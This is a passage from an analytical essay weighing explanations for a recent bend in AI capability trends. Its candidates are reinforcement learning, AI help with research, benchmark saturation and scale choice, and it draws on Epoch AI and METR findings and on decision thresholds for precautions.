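Progress had already sped up once, in 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning systems. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this change in four measures: the ECI, the length of the tasks that systems can complete, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data for each measure and tested how well they predicted the following six months. It then added the next result and repeated the test.

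Separate straight lines for reasoning systems and all other systems gave the best predictions on every measure except WeirdML. The reasoning systems started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study is stronger evidence that progress sped up than that reasoning caused it. The computing power used to answer questions also increased in the same few months that reasoning systems appeared.

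A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. Systems get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not trained them for such conditions. If so, the exception supports the training explanation, because better training should help most on the kinds of task developers train for. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning systems, so it could have missed a bend in the trend.

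The effect of reinforcement learning is certainly large enough to explain the residual. Pretraining loss doesn't capture this effect, because developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and discussed their limits as a measure of progress. In the figures that oaoage reproduces, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but AECI scores of 127 and 142.5. Something after pretraining therefore added 15.5 points, nearly three times Mythos Preview's residual, though some of that gain probably came from the extra computing that o1 uses when it answers.

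*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, by about a factor of two, when they adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025, which would explain why the residual appeared more than a year after the 2024 acceleration. But Anthropic had released a reasoning system, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. For the explanation to hold, the delay must have been in how much reinforcement learning Anthropic used, which outsiders can't easily check.

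### AI help with research

METR, by contrast, guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other factors had probably helped start the acceleration in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that METR's figures imply AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

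METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow research down. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers can use published scores to question the slope of 1.9, but they can't check the 80%.

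They can at least ask whether AI help is large enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Cotra assumes that it matters as much as their labour:

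speed of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported that internal systems made them about twelve times as productive. If those reports were right, AI help would be enough to explain the speed-up.

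That condition is hard to meet. METR's review of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were badly framed. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

The formula is uncertain too. In April Anthropic's staff reported an average gain of about four times. Under Cotra's formula, that gain would make algorithmic progress twice as fast, and overall progress about 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast if algorithms normally supply half to two-thirds of the total. Anthropic agreed that overall progress had less than doubled in speed, but estimated that doubling it would take roughly ten times the gain its staff had reported. The same survey answers are therefore consistent with AI help nearly doubling the pace or falling far short of that.

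Data from OpenAI also fit poorly with a simple version of the AI explanation. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI coding tools about tenfold after July, but the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Grendel1209 argues that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, a similar speedup should be visible at OpenAI, whose systems are nearly as good. A shortage of computing power could limit the number of experiments while AI makes each one more useful, but someone would need to measure how useful they are.

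METR's attribution must also explain why the faster pace continued. Cotra argues that sustaining a faster pace takes ever more research labour, because the easy improvements run out sooner. nostalgebraist's account of OpenAI is a counterexample, because OpenAI kept up its faster pace after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to do much research.

A result this surprising calls for strong evidence. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive forecast from Lifland and colleagues' statistical model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by November. Someone who accepted that forecast would need a Bayes factor of at least 24 to reach even odds, not far below the 28.6 that Jefferys and Berger calculated for relativity. Outsiders cannot calculate the Bayes factor in this case because of the redactions.

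### Anthropic's announcement

Cotra describes Anthropic's threshold as having two parts. Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI rather than other inputs, such as computing power.

In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a private version stated this less confidently, and that METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration factor of 1.97 from one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July systems had plausibly already crossed the factor-of-2 threshold.

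On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future systems, not on observations of current ones. The policy allows this, and a warning is more useful if it comes early. But a forecast is not a new observation, so the announcement adds little evidence about what caused the residual.

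### Faults in the index

The AECI may also have made the acceleration look larger than it was. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, and very high scores measure capability poorly. On a benchmark with WeirdML's slope, a rise from 95% to 97% corresponds to 6.6 ECI points, more than the whole residual. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the same problem with METR's measure of task length. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% chance of completing tasks of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

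Easy benchmarks make the estimate noisy but not necessarily too high, and wrong answer keys would usually make it too low. The noise is a good reason to doubt a conclusion drawn from Mythos Preview alone, but a weaker reason to doubt a trend across many later systems.

Another weakness is that few systems have scores on both Anthropic's internal tests and Epoch AI's public ones, so the link between the two sets of scores is uncertain. An error that raised every Claude score by three points would distort comparisons with OpenAI but leave the slope of Anthropic's own line unchanged. A false bend could appear, however, if Anthropic had judged its older systems mainly on public tests and its newer ones mainly on internal tests, and the link between the two was wrong.

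The measured acceleration also depends on which benchmarks and systems are included. Anthropic tried removing families of benchmarks and groups of systems. In one part of its report, it described the change in slope as relatively stable, but in another it wrote that the size of the change varied significantly. When METR included systems from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its systems to benchmarks less than other companies do.

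Anthropic's choice of benchmarks can't be the whole explanation, because nostalgebraist finds the late-2025 bend in the public ECI too. Both indices could still overstate progress on ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses ECI to predict the length of task that AI systems should complete 80% of the time, then compares this with what companies see in their own research. The predicted length is 33 times too long at OpenAI and 41 times too long at Google. A constant error would not bend a trend, so Naam's report that the gap is growing is more relevant, although the OpenAI comparison covers only June to October.

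Revenue is a check that doesn't use benchmarks. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. But combined growth can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Suppose a company with 90% of the revenue grows 3.5-fold a year and one with 10% grows 10-fold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total. Todd notes that Anthropic's rising share has had this effect.

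### Changing the scale

The AECI isn't an interval scale, so an evaluator could remove the bend in Anthropic's trend by renumbering the scale. The old trend put Anthropic's systems at about 148 in October 2025. If each point above 148 counted as roughly half a point, the slope would be the same before and after the bend.

But the same renumbering would have to work for other developers. OpenAI's trend bent upward in 2024, when GPT-4o was at 127, while Anthropic's systems had passed through the 130s without a bend. Shrinking the points above 148 would therefore leave OpenAI's bend in place. If we instead shrank the points above 127 to straighten OpenAI's line, Anthropic would appear to slow down in 2024. No single renumbering removes both bends, so something about the companies' progress must have changed.

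The choice of units still affects how large the acceleration looks, and therefore whether Anthropic has met a threshold of "twice as fast". Describing the result as two years of progress in one has the same problem, because it relies on extending the old trend in a straight line.

### The cost of being wrong

Astronomers wasted some eclipse expeditions looking for Vulcan, but little depended on how soon they learned that it didn't exist. AI developers and governments may have to act before anyone settles what caused Anthropic's residual. They could take expensive precautions against an acceleration that AI isn't causing, or dismiss one that AI is causing.

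If p is the probability that the AI explanation is right, a precaution is worth taking when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed one)

If missing a real acceleration would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of a real acceleration is above about 5%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, that probability would have to be above 50%.

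Lifland and colleagues think a missed alarm would be far worse than a false one. Mainly because of METR's report, they now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff in 2027. They argue that companies are not on track to make such a system safe, and they recommend an industry-wide pause. If AI isn't driving the acceleration, a pause would delay useful products, and people might take the next warning less seriously. Someone could also use the formula to justify almost anything by assuming that a missed alarm would do enough harm, so the estimate of harm needs evidence just as the probability does.

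Acting on the wrong cause can do harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. According to oaoage, Anthropic also fears that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

If systems really are improving twice as fast, developers need safeguards sooner, whether people or AI did the research. The cause matters more for predicting future progress, because a human breakthrough doesn't automatically lead to another, while better AI could keep speeding up the research that improves it.

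### Observations that would separate the explanations

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| A single human breakthrough | New systems improve at the old rate, a fixed distance above the old line |
| New training methods | Each developer speeds up once, mainly on tasks with answers that a program can check |
| AI help with research | Progress keeps speeding up as AI improves, and teams without the newest systems fall behind |
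| Faults in the index | The bend shrinks on harder tests that both old and new systems take |
| The choice of scale | Every developer's trend bends at the same level of capability |

The scores since April count against a single breakthrough as the explanation, and the different timing at OpenAI and Anthropic counts against the choice of scale. Training methods and AI help are harder to separate because both predict the faster slope that METR found. OpenAI could provide a test, since reasoning has already sped up its progress once. A second acceleration, as AI takes over more of its research, would be hard to attribute to the same change in training.

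Anthropic's latest results don't yet show progress speeding up further. Lifland reports that an unreleased system has an AECI of 186.3, about seven points above Fable 5.2. According to a calculation in a reply to the post, the recent pace would have led to about the same score. But a few months of steady progress are weak evidence that AI isn't helping, because its help could be offsetting the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

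An experiment inside a company would be more informative. Anthropic could give its newest system to a random half of its research teams and a year-old system to the rest, then compare how much each group's discoveries reduce the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard. The teams would have to keep their findings separate for a few months, which would be expensive, but the comparison wouldn't depend on the AECI or on researchers' estimates of their own productivity.
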